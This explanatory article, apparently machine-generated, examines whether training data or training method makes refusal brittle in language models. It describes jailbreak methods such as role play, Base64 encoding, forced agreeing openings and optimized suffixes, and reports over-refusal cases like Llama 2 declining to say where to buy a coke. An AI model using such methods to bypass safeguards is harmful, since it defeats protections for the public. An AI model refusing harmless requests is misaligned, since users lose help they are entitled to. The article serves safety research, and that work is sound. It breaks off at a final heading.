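# Whether Training Data or Training Method Makes Refusal Brittle in Language Models

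## What brittle refusal is and how models learn to refuse

A language model refuses when it declines to do what the user asked. Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude train them to refuse requests that would help someone commit a crime or injure people, and to answer nearly everything else. This training mostly works on plainly worded requests, but it often fails when the request is rephrased, when the reply already begins by complying, or when the model is trained further on unrelated material. It also makes models refuse some harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Refusal with these faults is brittle, and researchers disagree about whether the brittleness comes mainly from the training data or the training method.

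A model with brittle refusal may answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) reproduces an exchange in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, declined to help with a minor act of vandalism but answered the same question when the user also told it to start its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, and the model replied that it could not help anyone obtain illegal drugs.

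### Four kinds of brittleness

Researchers have studied failure on reworded requests the most. A rewording that gets past a refusal is called a jailbreak. It may present the request as role play, put it into code, or forbid the phrases that refusals usually contain. Wei and colleagues tried about thirty rewordings on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. In plain wording, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none, but for every request, at least one jailbreak worked on each model. A popular role-play prompt succeeded on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude, though other attacks still worked on Claude. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically against harmful role play.

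Refusal can also fail once a response has begun with agreement. A model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each choice depends on all the text before it. In the text models first learn from, eager agreement rarely turns into refusal a few words later, so a model that has opened with agreement tends to carry on. Wei and colleagues found that instructing GPT-4 to open with agreement worked on 22% of their requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was "Hello!" Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can skip the instruction and write the opening words directly. Qi and colleagues later measured how much refusal depends on the first few tokens and described such refusal as shallow.

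A third weakness appears only when someone trains the model again. Businesses routinely adapt a finished chat model to their own tasks, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new training data contains nothing harmful. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. Under ordinary supervised training, jailbreaks succeeded more often as the amount of training increased.

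Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which the model declines a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill an opponent in a video game. It sometimes identified the harmless meaning of a request and still refused. At other times it refused and then answered, as when it warned a user against "killing time" at an airport and then listed ways to pass the time there.

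### How researchers measure refusal

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an answer. Wei and colleagues labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, but did not grade the answers' quality. Many later teams automated the labelling by counting every response without a recognisable refusal phrase as a successful attack.

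Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how misleading that shortcut can be. They tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic broke GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, holds 313 forbidden requests in six categories, such as violence and disinformation, and scores each response as

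$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing reply with nothing useful in it. The team compared automated scorers with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Scoring by matching refusal phrases overstated harm by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, and its ranking of 17 jailbreak methods was negatively correlated with the human ranking. The StrongREJECT scorer overstated harm by 0.01. Phrase matching errs partly because jailbreaks tend to make models less capable as well as more compliant.

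For disguised requests, many researchers use the WildJailbreak dataset. It comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a project of the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. The team searched logs of real conversations for the tricks users try on chatbots, found about 5,700 distinct tactics, and had language models combine them into new attacks. The dataset pairs 262,000 prompts with responses and covers harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and disguised form. It serves as both training material and a test.

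XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. It also includes 200 contrasting unsafe questions, so a model can't pass by answering everything. Röttger and colleagues read the responses themselves and separated full refusals from partial ones. Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (the developer's instructions placed before the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. It complied with none of the unsafe ones. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model fully refused under 1% of the safe questions and complied with most of the unsafe ones.

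The other two kinds of brittleness have no comparably established benchmark. Researchers test how a model handles a bad opening by supplying the first words of a compliant answer and checking whether it still refuses. They test for loss of refusal after further training by running the same attacks before and after that training.

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train Google's Gemma-2-9B to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Gemma learns to copy model responses. In reasoning-augmented SFT, the responses it copies begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third method, ORPO, contrasts a better response with a worse one.

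| Version of Gemma-2-9B | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Reasoning-augmented SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

The ORPO version scores almost perfectly in every column except the last. The reasoning version hardly ever refused a harmless question but answered well over a third of the disguised harmful ones. Over-refusal can come with greater safety, since a model that refused everything would score 0% on attacks and 100% on over-refusal. But that trade-off doesn't explain the SFT version, which does poorly in every column. Refusal that depends on alarming words would produce this mixture, because the model would refuse a blunt harmful request, answer the same request in disguise, and refuse a gardener who wants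 to kill weeds.

These percentages are safer to compare with each other than with figures from other studies. Nguyen and colleagues used the StrongREJECT requests but judged the responses with a different classifier, and they detected over-refusal by matching phrases. Röttger and colleagues had found that phrase matching misreads GPT-4's condolences on a dead hamster as a refusal, because the reply begins with "I'm sorry". *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judging systems, some of which return a yes or no and others a score that needs a cut-off. In *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban report that jailbreak success also varies with the attacker's access and the number of attempts allowed. They found no single safety protocol in consistent use across leading models.

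### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently and has little tendency to refuse, as the first row of the table shows. All later training, up to the finished assistant, is called post-training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard sequence: fine-tune the base model on good responses, collect human preferences between pairs of its answers, then use reinforcement learning to push the model towards the answers people prefer.

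In the formulas below, $x$ is a request, $y$ is a response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ responds to $x$ with $y$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

SFT needs requests with one written response each. For safety, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

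where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. It rewards the model for finding each next token of the written response likely. Bad responses appear nowhere in it. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, demonstrated the consequence on a small model. They trained it only on the responses that people had preferred in a public set of dialogues, and watched the probability of the rejected responses rise as well. Both kinds sound like an assistant talking, and the loss never marked one of them as wrong.

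Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brings in the comparison. It needs pairs of responses in which a person has marked one as better, and from these a second network, the reward model, learns to give a response a numerical score $r(x,y)$. The language model then writes its own responses to a supply of requests, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

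The loss is the same expression with its sign reversed. The first term rewards high-scoring responses. The second penalizes moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model this stage started from. KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Without this penalty, the model could drift into responses unlike any the reward model was trained to score, or collapse into a few stock answers.

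Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the RLHF problem, in which the best model multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the total is one. Turned around, that equation expresses the reward through the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The rescaling factor is the same for both responses to a request, so it cancels when one compares them. What remains is a loss on pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

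$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho(y)$ is above 1 when the model in training assigns a response a higher probability than the reference model does, and the function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. DPO rewards the model for favouring the preferred response over the rejected one by a wider margin than the reference model does. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the largest effect on the weights, and the effect fades once the margin is wide. DPO needs the labelled pairs and a frozen copy of the reference model. The original method samples the pairs from that reference model, though developers often reuse public collections of responses from other models.

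ORPO, which stands for odds ratio preference optimization, drops the reference model and the preliminary SFT stage. Hong and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}_\theta = \frac{p_\theta}{1 - p_\theta}$$

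*RainbowPO* (2024) explains that $p_\theta$ is a per-token average (the geometric mean of the token probabilities), so responses are not penalized just for being long. The first part rewards imitating the good response, and the second rewards giving it higher odds than the bad one. The weight $\lambda$ is small, between 0.1 and 0.25 in the larger models Hong and colleagues trained. They designed the method for general helpfulness, and the evidence on refusal comes from other teams. Vennemeyer and colleagues, for instance, print simplified losses for DPO and ORPO that leave out the reference model and the odds, so two papers that use the same name may describe slightly different training.

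SFT can train on a refusal alone, while DPO and ORPO also need a rejected answer to pair with it, and RLHF needs new responses from the model being trained. Changing the method therefore usually changes the data too. Reasoning-augmented SFT keeps the SFT loss and changes only the responses, so it differs from ordinary SFT in data as much as in method, though Nguyen and colleagues treat it as a difference in method.

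### Where the argument began

The current dispute goes back to *Jailbroken*, in which Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict, such as an instruction to begin with agreement. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more than safety training does, so the model has abilities that no refusal example covered. For example, requests written in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, worked on 34% of the test set with GPT-4. They worked on only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, mainly because that model could not read them.

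Wei and colleagues attributed competing objectives to what training optimizes rather than to the dataset or model size. They pointed to the RLHF objective used for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which includes a KL penalty and a term that rewards the model for predicting pretraining text. Training therefore has to balance safety against the model's earlier behavior. The argument is stronger for the pretraining term than for the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference model. If the reference model already refuses harmful requests, the penalty helps preserve those refusals too.

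They doubted that scale would help with mismatched generalization, since more data and larger models do not guarantee that refusal will generalize as widely as ability. They could not inspect how GPT-4 or Claude was trained, and described their evidence for both explanations as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two together as the prominent hypothesis about a failure that researchers do not understand well enough.

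### Four answers

Those who blame the data argue that safety examples cover too few cases. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the problem as overfitting, in which a model trained to refuse on a limited set of examples learns the patterns of that set. *WildTeaming at Scale* found about two jailbreak tactics per prompt in three public safety datasets, compared with more than six in attacks written by real users. This comparison somewhat favors the data explanation, because the team kept only user prompts that had already succeeded against a lightly trained model. Röttger and colleagues explain over-refusal in a similar way and call it lexical overfitting. If words like "killing" appeared mostly in violent contexts in Llama 2's safety data, the model would learn to refuse prompts that contain them. They could not check this because Meta had published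 no details of the data. If the data explanation is right, adding disguised attacks and harmless look-alikes to the training data should reduce brittleness without any change to the training loss.

A second camp holds that the training objective teaches a shortcut regardless of the data. *Jailbroken* presents one version of this view in its account of competing objectives. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* analyzes DPO's gradients and finds the loss poorly suited to learning refusal. Its proposed replacement trains the model to refuse even after part of an unsafe answer has been written, and separately to unlearn harmful knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that the training method, and not just the data, changes how a model computes a refusal. If this camp is right, training on more examples with the same loss should not fix the weakness.

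Data and method may also make refusal brittle only in combination, so that neither has a fixed share of the effect. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a pattern like this when they compared six training objectives, although they studied later training on ordinary tasks rather than the original safety training. The choice of objective made little difference to jailbreak success after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, but a large difference by 200,000 to 400,000 tokens. Models trained with SFT and DPO became vulnerable fastest, and those trained with ORPO ended with the lowest jailbreak success.

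The last answer is that the cause lies largely outside post-training. Wei and colleagues suggested that fully resolving competing objectives might mean building human values into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' shortest training runs, results clustered by model family and not by training objective, which also suggests that the base model matters. Some of what tests record as brittleness arises after training. When Röttger and colleagues ran Llama 2 without its original system prompt, full refusals of safe questions fell from 38% to 14% with no change to the weights.

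## How an experiment can separate data from method

To find out how much brittleness comes from the training data and how much from the training method, researchers have to change each one while keeping the other fixed. They usually use a factorial design, in which they train a separate copy of the same base model with each combination of at least two datasets and two methods, then run the same tests on each model. Two datasets and two methods give four models, and researchers can use their attack success rates to calculate the average effect of the data, the average effect of the method, and the interaction, which is how much the effect of one depends on the other.

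### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. The narrow dataset might contain only bluntly worded harmful requests, the medium one might add a few disguised attacks, and the broad one might add many.

| Attack success (invented) | Narrow data | Medium data | Broad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50% | 42% | 30% |
| Preference optimization | 40% | 27% | 5% |

Take the narrow and broad datasets first. Broad data lowers attack success by 20 points under SFT and by 35 under preference optimization, so the data effect is the average, 27.5 points. Preference optimization lowers it by 10 points on narrow data and 25 on broad data, which makes the method effect 17.5. The interaction is the difference between the two data effects, 35 − 20 = 15 points. Writing $a$ for attack success, with S or P for the method and N or B for the data:

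$$\text{data} = \frac{(a_{SN}-a_{SB})+(a_{PN}-a_{PB})}{2}, \qquad \text{method} = \frac{(a_{SN}-a_{PN})+(a_{SB}-a_{PB})}{2}$$

$$\text{interaction} = (a_{PN}-a_{PB})-(a_{SN}-a_{SB})$$

The data has the larger effect in these figures, but that ranking depends on which datasets the team compared. If it had compared the narrow dataset with the medium one, using the same two methods, the data effect would have been the average of 8 and 13, or 10.5 points, and the method effect would have been the average of 10 and 15, or 12.5 points. So the claim that brittleness comes "mainly" from the data is meaningful only for a stated range of datasets and methods. A team that compares a poor dataset with an excellent one, using two similar losses, will probably conclude that the data matters more.

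Something similar happens with real figures. Vennemeyer and colleagues tried each of their six training objectives on four datasets. After training on school mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time with SFT and 6.8% with ORPO. After training on legal questions, the rates were 12.3% and 11.9%. On average, the choice of dataset therefore made a difference of about 4.5 points and the choice of method about 1. With KL-regularized fine-tuning, the rates were 11.5% for mathematics and 12.0% for law. If this method replaces SFT in the comparison with ORPO, the data effect is 2.8 points and the method effect 2.4. These effects are rough because each rate has a margin of error of 1 to 2 points. The rates also average over short and long training runs, and the methods differed much more in the long ones.

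An interaction also means that the blame can't be divided into fixed percentages. In the invented example, attack success is 45 points lower with preference optimization on broad data than with SFT on narrow data. If the team improves the data first, the data accounts for 20 of those points. If it changes the method first, the data accounts for 35. The data's share is therefore 44% or 78%, depending on the order, and neither order is more correct.

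The size of the interaction also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or proportions. If preference optimization on broad data had scored 24% instead of 5%, broad data would have removed two-fifths of successful attacks under both methods. There would be no interaction in proportional terms, but there would still be one in percentage points, because the rate would have fallen by 20 points under one method and 16 under the other. And when a model's attack success rate is already near zero, better data can't lower it much further, so the data can look unimportant for that method because the test is too easy. Reporting the rate for every combination lets readers check for both problems.

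### What a study of one factor can prove

A study that varies only the data can show that data matters, but it can't show how much the method matters. Suppose a team uses SFT throughout and attack success falls from 50% to 30% when it replaces narrow data with broad data. If nothing else changed, the data caused the fall. Another team might train with both methods on narrow data and find that preference optimization lowers attack success by 10 points. These two results don't establish that data matters twice as much as method, because neither team tried preference optimization on broad data. Adding the two effects predicts an attack success rate of 20% for that combination, but the rate in the table is 5%.

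Finding no effect is just as hard to generalize. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how models acquire values in post-training, found that preference optimization on widely used datasets hardly changed the values a model had learned during SFT. The preferred and rejected responses in those datasets expressed similar values, so this result alone could not show that the method was unimportant. When the researchers built pairs with a wider gap in values, preference optimization overrode the earlier values, and the result varied with the algorithm. Refusal may not behave the same way, but in this case the effect of the method clearly depended on the data.

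Researchers often study only one factor for practical reasons. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) concentrated on datasets for SFT because each preference algorithm works only with certain kinds of data, which makes methods hard to compare cleanly. As a check, it ran DPO on Llama models fine-tuned on three different data mixtures, and the mixture that had done best under SFT did best again. This is good evidence that the ranking of the datasets holds when the method changes, but it doesn't show whether a better dataset helps more than a better method. An earlier project, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), tried to separate the factors in preference training more fully. It varied the preference data, the reward model, the starting model and the prompts, and compared DPO with PPO, a standard RL algorithm.

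### On-policy data is both data and method

Researchers can't hold the training text fixed in RL because the model writes the responses as it trains. The model learns from these responses, which are called on-policy data, but they are also part of the method because the algorithm determines when the model writes them and what happens to them afterwards.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated some of these differences with a two-by-two design. They were studying forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, on chemistry questions with four algorithms:

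| | Fixed responses from outside | On-policy responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from correct answers only | SFT | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Also learns to avoid wrong answers | SimPO | GRPO |

SimPO is a method similar to DPO. GRPO is an RL algorithm that scores several responses to the same request and favors those that score above the group's average. 1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. In the experiment, models trained with 1–0 Reinforce kept their earlier abilities about as well as those trained with GRPO, while models trained with SimPO lost them much as SFT models did. So the difference came mainly from the source of the responses, and learning from wrong answers had little effect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the gap between RL and SFT in terms of the same two factors.

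*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached the same view by removing parts of GRPO. Models trained without its KL penalty forgot about as little as before, except for Llama models trained to follow precise instructions. The paper also tested REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare each response with the rest of its group. Models trained with REINFORCE learned the new tasks less well but still forgot far less than those trained with SFT. On the instruction task with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average scores on other tasks fell by 27.8 points after SFT, 7.7 after REINFORCE and 3.4 after GRPO.

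Neither result is directly about refusal. Chen and colleagues included two sets of safety prompts among their tasks, but the drop they report averages safety with mathematics, general knowledge and other abilities, so a method could score well on that average and still weaken refusal.

Researchers can try to separate the effect of the text from that of the loss by saving the responses that a model writes during RL and using them for SFT on a fresh copy of the starting model. Chen and colleagues tried this with GRPO. The copy learned the new tasks slightly less well than the RL model and forgot only slightly more. Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT on data from a model that had already been through RL, and matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. If refusal followed the same pattern, most of RL's advantage would come from the responses. If the SFT copy's refusal were more brittle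 than the RL model's, the cause would be less certain. It might be the loss, or it might be that the stored responses are no longer on-policy, because a different copy of the model wrote them.

A second test keeps the SFT loss fixed and varies which model wrote the responses and when. Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting when the responses came from a larger model, and also when the starting model wrote them all in advance. When the model being trained wrote a new set at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. A developer with two complete pipelines could also swap the responses between them.

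Choosing different responses can reverse the ranking of the methods. Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task in which a small network had to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. SFT caused more forgetting than RL when the correct labels were chosen arbitrarily, but less when they were chosen to keep the network as close as possible to its starting behavior. A study of refusal should therefore treat the source of the responses as a third factor, alongside the requests and the loss, rather than assign it to "data" or "method" in advance.

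### Other differences between training runs

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) compares training runs that differ in several ways at once. The researchers edited the weights of five chat models to suppress refusal, using a form of activation steering, which weakens or strengthens a pattern of internal activity linked to some behavior. The models' average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. When the researchers trained the edited models further, the rate rose to 61% after SFT but only to 7% after RLHF.

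Glass and colleagues warn against interpreting this large gap as an effect of the training method. The SFT and RLHF runs also differed in their data and training settings. The SFT runs used OpenOrca, a general dataset. The team estimates that about 0.1% of its responses are refusals, or roughly 260 of the 262,144 examples. The RLHF runs took only the requests from a different dataset and relied on a reward model to give harmful answers lower scores. The SFT runs also had ten times the learning rate and more than twice as many training steps. The team proposes a further experiment that varies the share of refusals in the SFT data.

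Preference methods also add data in the form of rejected responses. Vennemeyer and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of training tokens for all six objectives, but the rejected responses for DPO and ORPO included unsafe answers, and ordinary SFT had no equivalent. ORPO's low attack success might therefore come from its loss or from these examples of what not to say. The need for pairs can also change the set of prompts. Nguyen and colleagues trained with SFT on 20,000 prompts and with ORPO on 11,179.

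The first remedy is to train SFT on the same requests and preferred responses that appear in the pairs. A second SFT version could also learn from the rejected responses, with a marker before each request to show whether a safe or an unsafe response follows, as in conditional fine-tuning, another of the six objectives. The team can also keep DPO fixed and change only the rejected responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the preferred responses, so the additional text in the rejected responses is less of a concern for general performance. It may still matter a good deal for safety, because an unsafe rejected response is an example of the behavior the developer wants to prevent.

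In a factorial design, reasoning-augmented SFT counts as a change of data. Its responses are longer, so the model trains on more tokens per request and does more computation before giving its final answer. A fair comparison needs a version of the data with the same requests and final answers but no reasoning. A third version, which replaces the reasoning with equally long text unrelated to safety, would show whether length alone explains the benefit.

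When preference optimization or RL follows SFT, the final model has had more training than the SFT-only model it is compared with. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. It uses balanced data before the final stage, so most models enter that stage with no strong leaning. This keeps values learned in an earlier stage from being mistaken for an effect of the last one. But the paper does not test SFT followed by more SFT. A study of refusal needs that control, with the same starting checkpoint and the same amount of computation in the second stage, to separate the effect of the method from that of the extra training.

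Using identical settings for every method can put one of them at a disadvantage. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, reports that DPO needs much lower learning rates than SFT. One reason is that each DPO example contains two responses, which effectively doubles the amount of text behind every update. But tuning each method for performance on the new task can increase forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that SFT often needed a high learning rate to do well on the task, and this led to a lot of forgetting. A lower rate reduced forgetting but never reached the same performance, even with more passes through the data.

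It is better to try a range of settings for each method and compare the best trade-offs. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models and plotted new learning against forgetting. For refusal, a team could plot attack success against over-refusal and see which method has fewer successful attacks at the same over-refusal rate.

Training methods can also differ in how much a model learns from the same amount of training. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, Vennemeyer and colleagues' ORPO model had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems. After the same number of tokens, a model trained with inoculation prompting, a form of SFT in which some requests explicitly ask for bad behavior, had an attack success rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%. Saving checkpoints throughout each run allows researchers to compare models at equal training and at equal ability.

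Researchers can also match checkpoints by their KL divergence from the base model, measured on a common set of requests. This tests whether one method makes refusal more brittle only because it changes the model more. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in their toy task and 71% in their language models. Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 and some clear exceptions. For example, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on general knowledge using either its own responses or those of a larger model. Training on the larger model's responses moved it further from its starting point (48.4 compared with 39.3) but lowered its scores on other tasks less (28.9 points compared with 34.6).

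Matching RL and SFT models on KL divergence can also hide a real advantage of RL. If RL protects refusal by changing the model less, comparing models that have changed equally leaves out that benefit. The matched comparison helps explain a difference between the methods, but the unmatched one is needed to measure its full size.

Two runs with identical settings can differ because of the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the examples. Glass and colleagues repeated one RLHF run five times and got refusal rates between 13% and 16%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. That spread is small, but refusal barely changed in that condition, and runs that alter the model more may vary more. If the standard deviation between runs is $s$ and each combination has $n$ runs, the standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$ for a main effect and $2s/\sqrt{n}$ for the interaction. Measuring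 the interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many runs.

Small test sets also add uncertainty. Glass and colleagues tested one model on 100 harmful prompts after SFT and measured a refusal rate of 51%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 61%. More prompts would narrow that interval, and using the same prompts for every model makes estimates of the differences between models more precise.

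Every model should be trained and tested with the same chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's request ends and the model's response begins. Otherwise a model may look brittle because the test uses a format it wasn't trained on. A team that wants to study the template's effect can vary it as another factor in the experiment.

The experiment should also use the same automated judge throughout, but that isn't enough if the judge's mistakes favor one method. Glass and colleagues compared a language-model judge with phrase matching on 3,000 responses. The two agreed on 92.4% of them, but phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 63.1% and the judge gave 58.6%. Most disagreements involved responses that opened with a warning and then complied. If one training method produces many more of these responses than another, phrase matching will show a false difference between the methods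 or hide a real one. People should therefore label a sample from every combination of data and method, without knowing which model wrote each response, and the team should check whether the judge's error rate varies across the combinations.

### An adequate experiment

An adequate experiment could use three sets of requests (narrow, medium and broad), two losses (SFT and a preference loss) and two sources of responses (fixed and on-policy). With five random seeds for each of the twelve combinations, it would require 60 training runs per base model, plus shorter runs to find suitable learning rates. The SFT models would train on the same preferred responses as the preference models, and an extra control would train on the rejected responses with the SFT loss. All the models would start from the same checkpoint and use the same chat template, and the team would save checkpoints during training.

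The experiment needs at least two base models, because the starting model can change which method looks better. Chen and colleagues showed this in a simulation with simple bell curves. A starting model with a single peak lost less of its earlier behavior under the SFT-like objective than under the RL-like one. The reverse was true for a starting model with two peaks, which they consider closer to a real language model.

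The team would test each model with disguised harmful requests, with responses that already begin to comply, after a fixed amount of further training, and with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Before training any models, the team would choose the main measure for each test and the smallest difference it would count as important. It would publish the rate for every combination of data and method and the spread across seeds, as well as the averages.

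## Experiments that change the safety data

The best-known experiments on the content of safety data are in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi, Panda and colleagues. They first measured where in a response the model had changed after safety training. They then used new training examples to deal with responses that have already begun to comply, and a new loss to deal with refusals that disappear during further training.

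### How deep refusal goes

Chat models tend to refuse in the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". The team tested how much these openings matter by adding them to the start of the corresponding base models' responses. Base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without a set opening, but to only 2.1% when its response had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For base Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining rarely go on to help, so safety training can make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words.

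To check whether it had done so, the team paired each instruction $x$ with a harmful answer $y$, written by a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At each position $k$ in the answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of the chat model and the base model:

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right]$$

In both model families, the divergence between the chat and base models was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

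Qi and colleagues explain shallow refusal differently for SFT and RLHF. People who write SFT examples don't answer half of a dangerous question and then refuse, so the data contains no examples of recovering from a harmful opening. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalize. The first explanation describes a gap in the data, while the second describes a consequence of training on the model's own samples. Other researchers have derived shallow refusal mathematically from standard training. The KL measurement compares finished models, so it doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

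### Examples that start badly and recover

The data remedy supplies the missing recoveries. Each training example combines a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The response starts with the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and then breaks off, often in mid-sentence, into the refusal. The loss on these examples is the ordinary SFT loss, applied only to the refusal:

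$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The team wrote 256 such examples and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on them for ten passes. To keep the model helpful, they mixed 16 of these examples in each batch with 64 harmless requests, paired with the model's own earlier answers.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success before | Attack success after |
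|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The suffix attack, GCG, uses an automated search to find a string of characters that makes the model likely to open with agreement. The sampling attack generates responses under many settings and keeps the most harmful one. Neither attack appeared in the training examples, so the improvement against them is better evidence of deeper refusal than the improvement against supplied openings, which closely resemble those examples. The suffix attack still worked on nearly a fifth of requests. General helpfulness barely changed, with the model's win rate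 against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%, but that test isn't designed to detect over-refusal.

The team compared the retrained model with the untouched one, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the recovery examples from that of the extra safety training. A control could have used the same 256 instructions and refusals without the harmful openings. Llama had written those refusals itself, so the control would probably have changed the model very little, but this is a guess. The team had to start from a finished chat model because Meta had not released its safety data or training pipeline. The experiment shows that a small amount of new data can deepen refusal in a model that already refuses, but not how the original refusal became shallow.

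### A loss that protects the opening tokens

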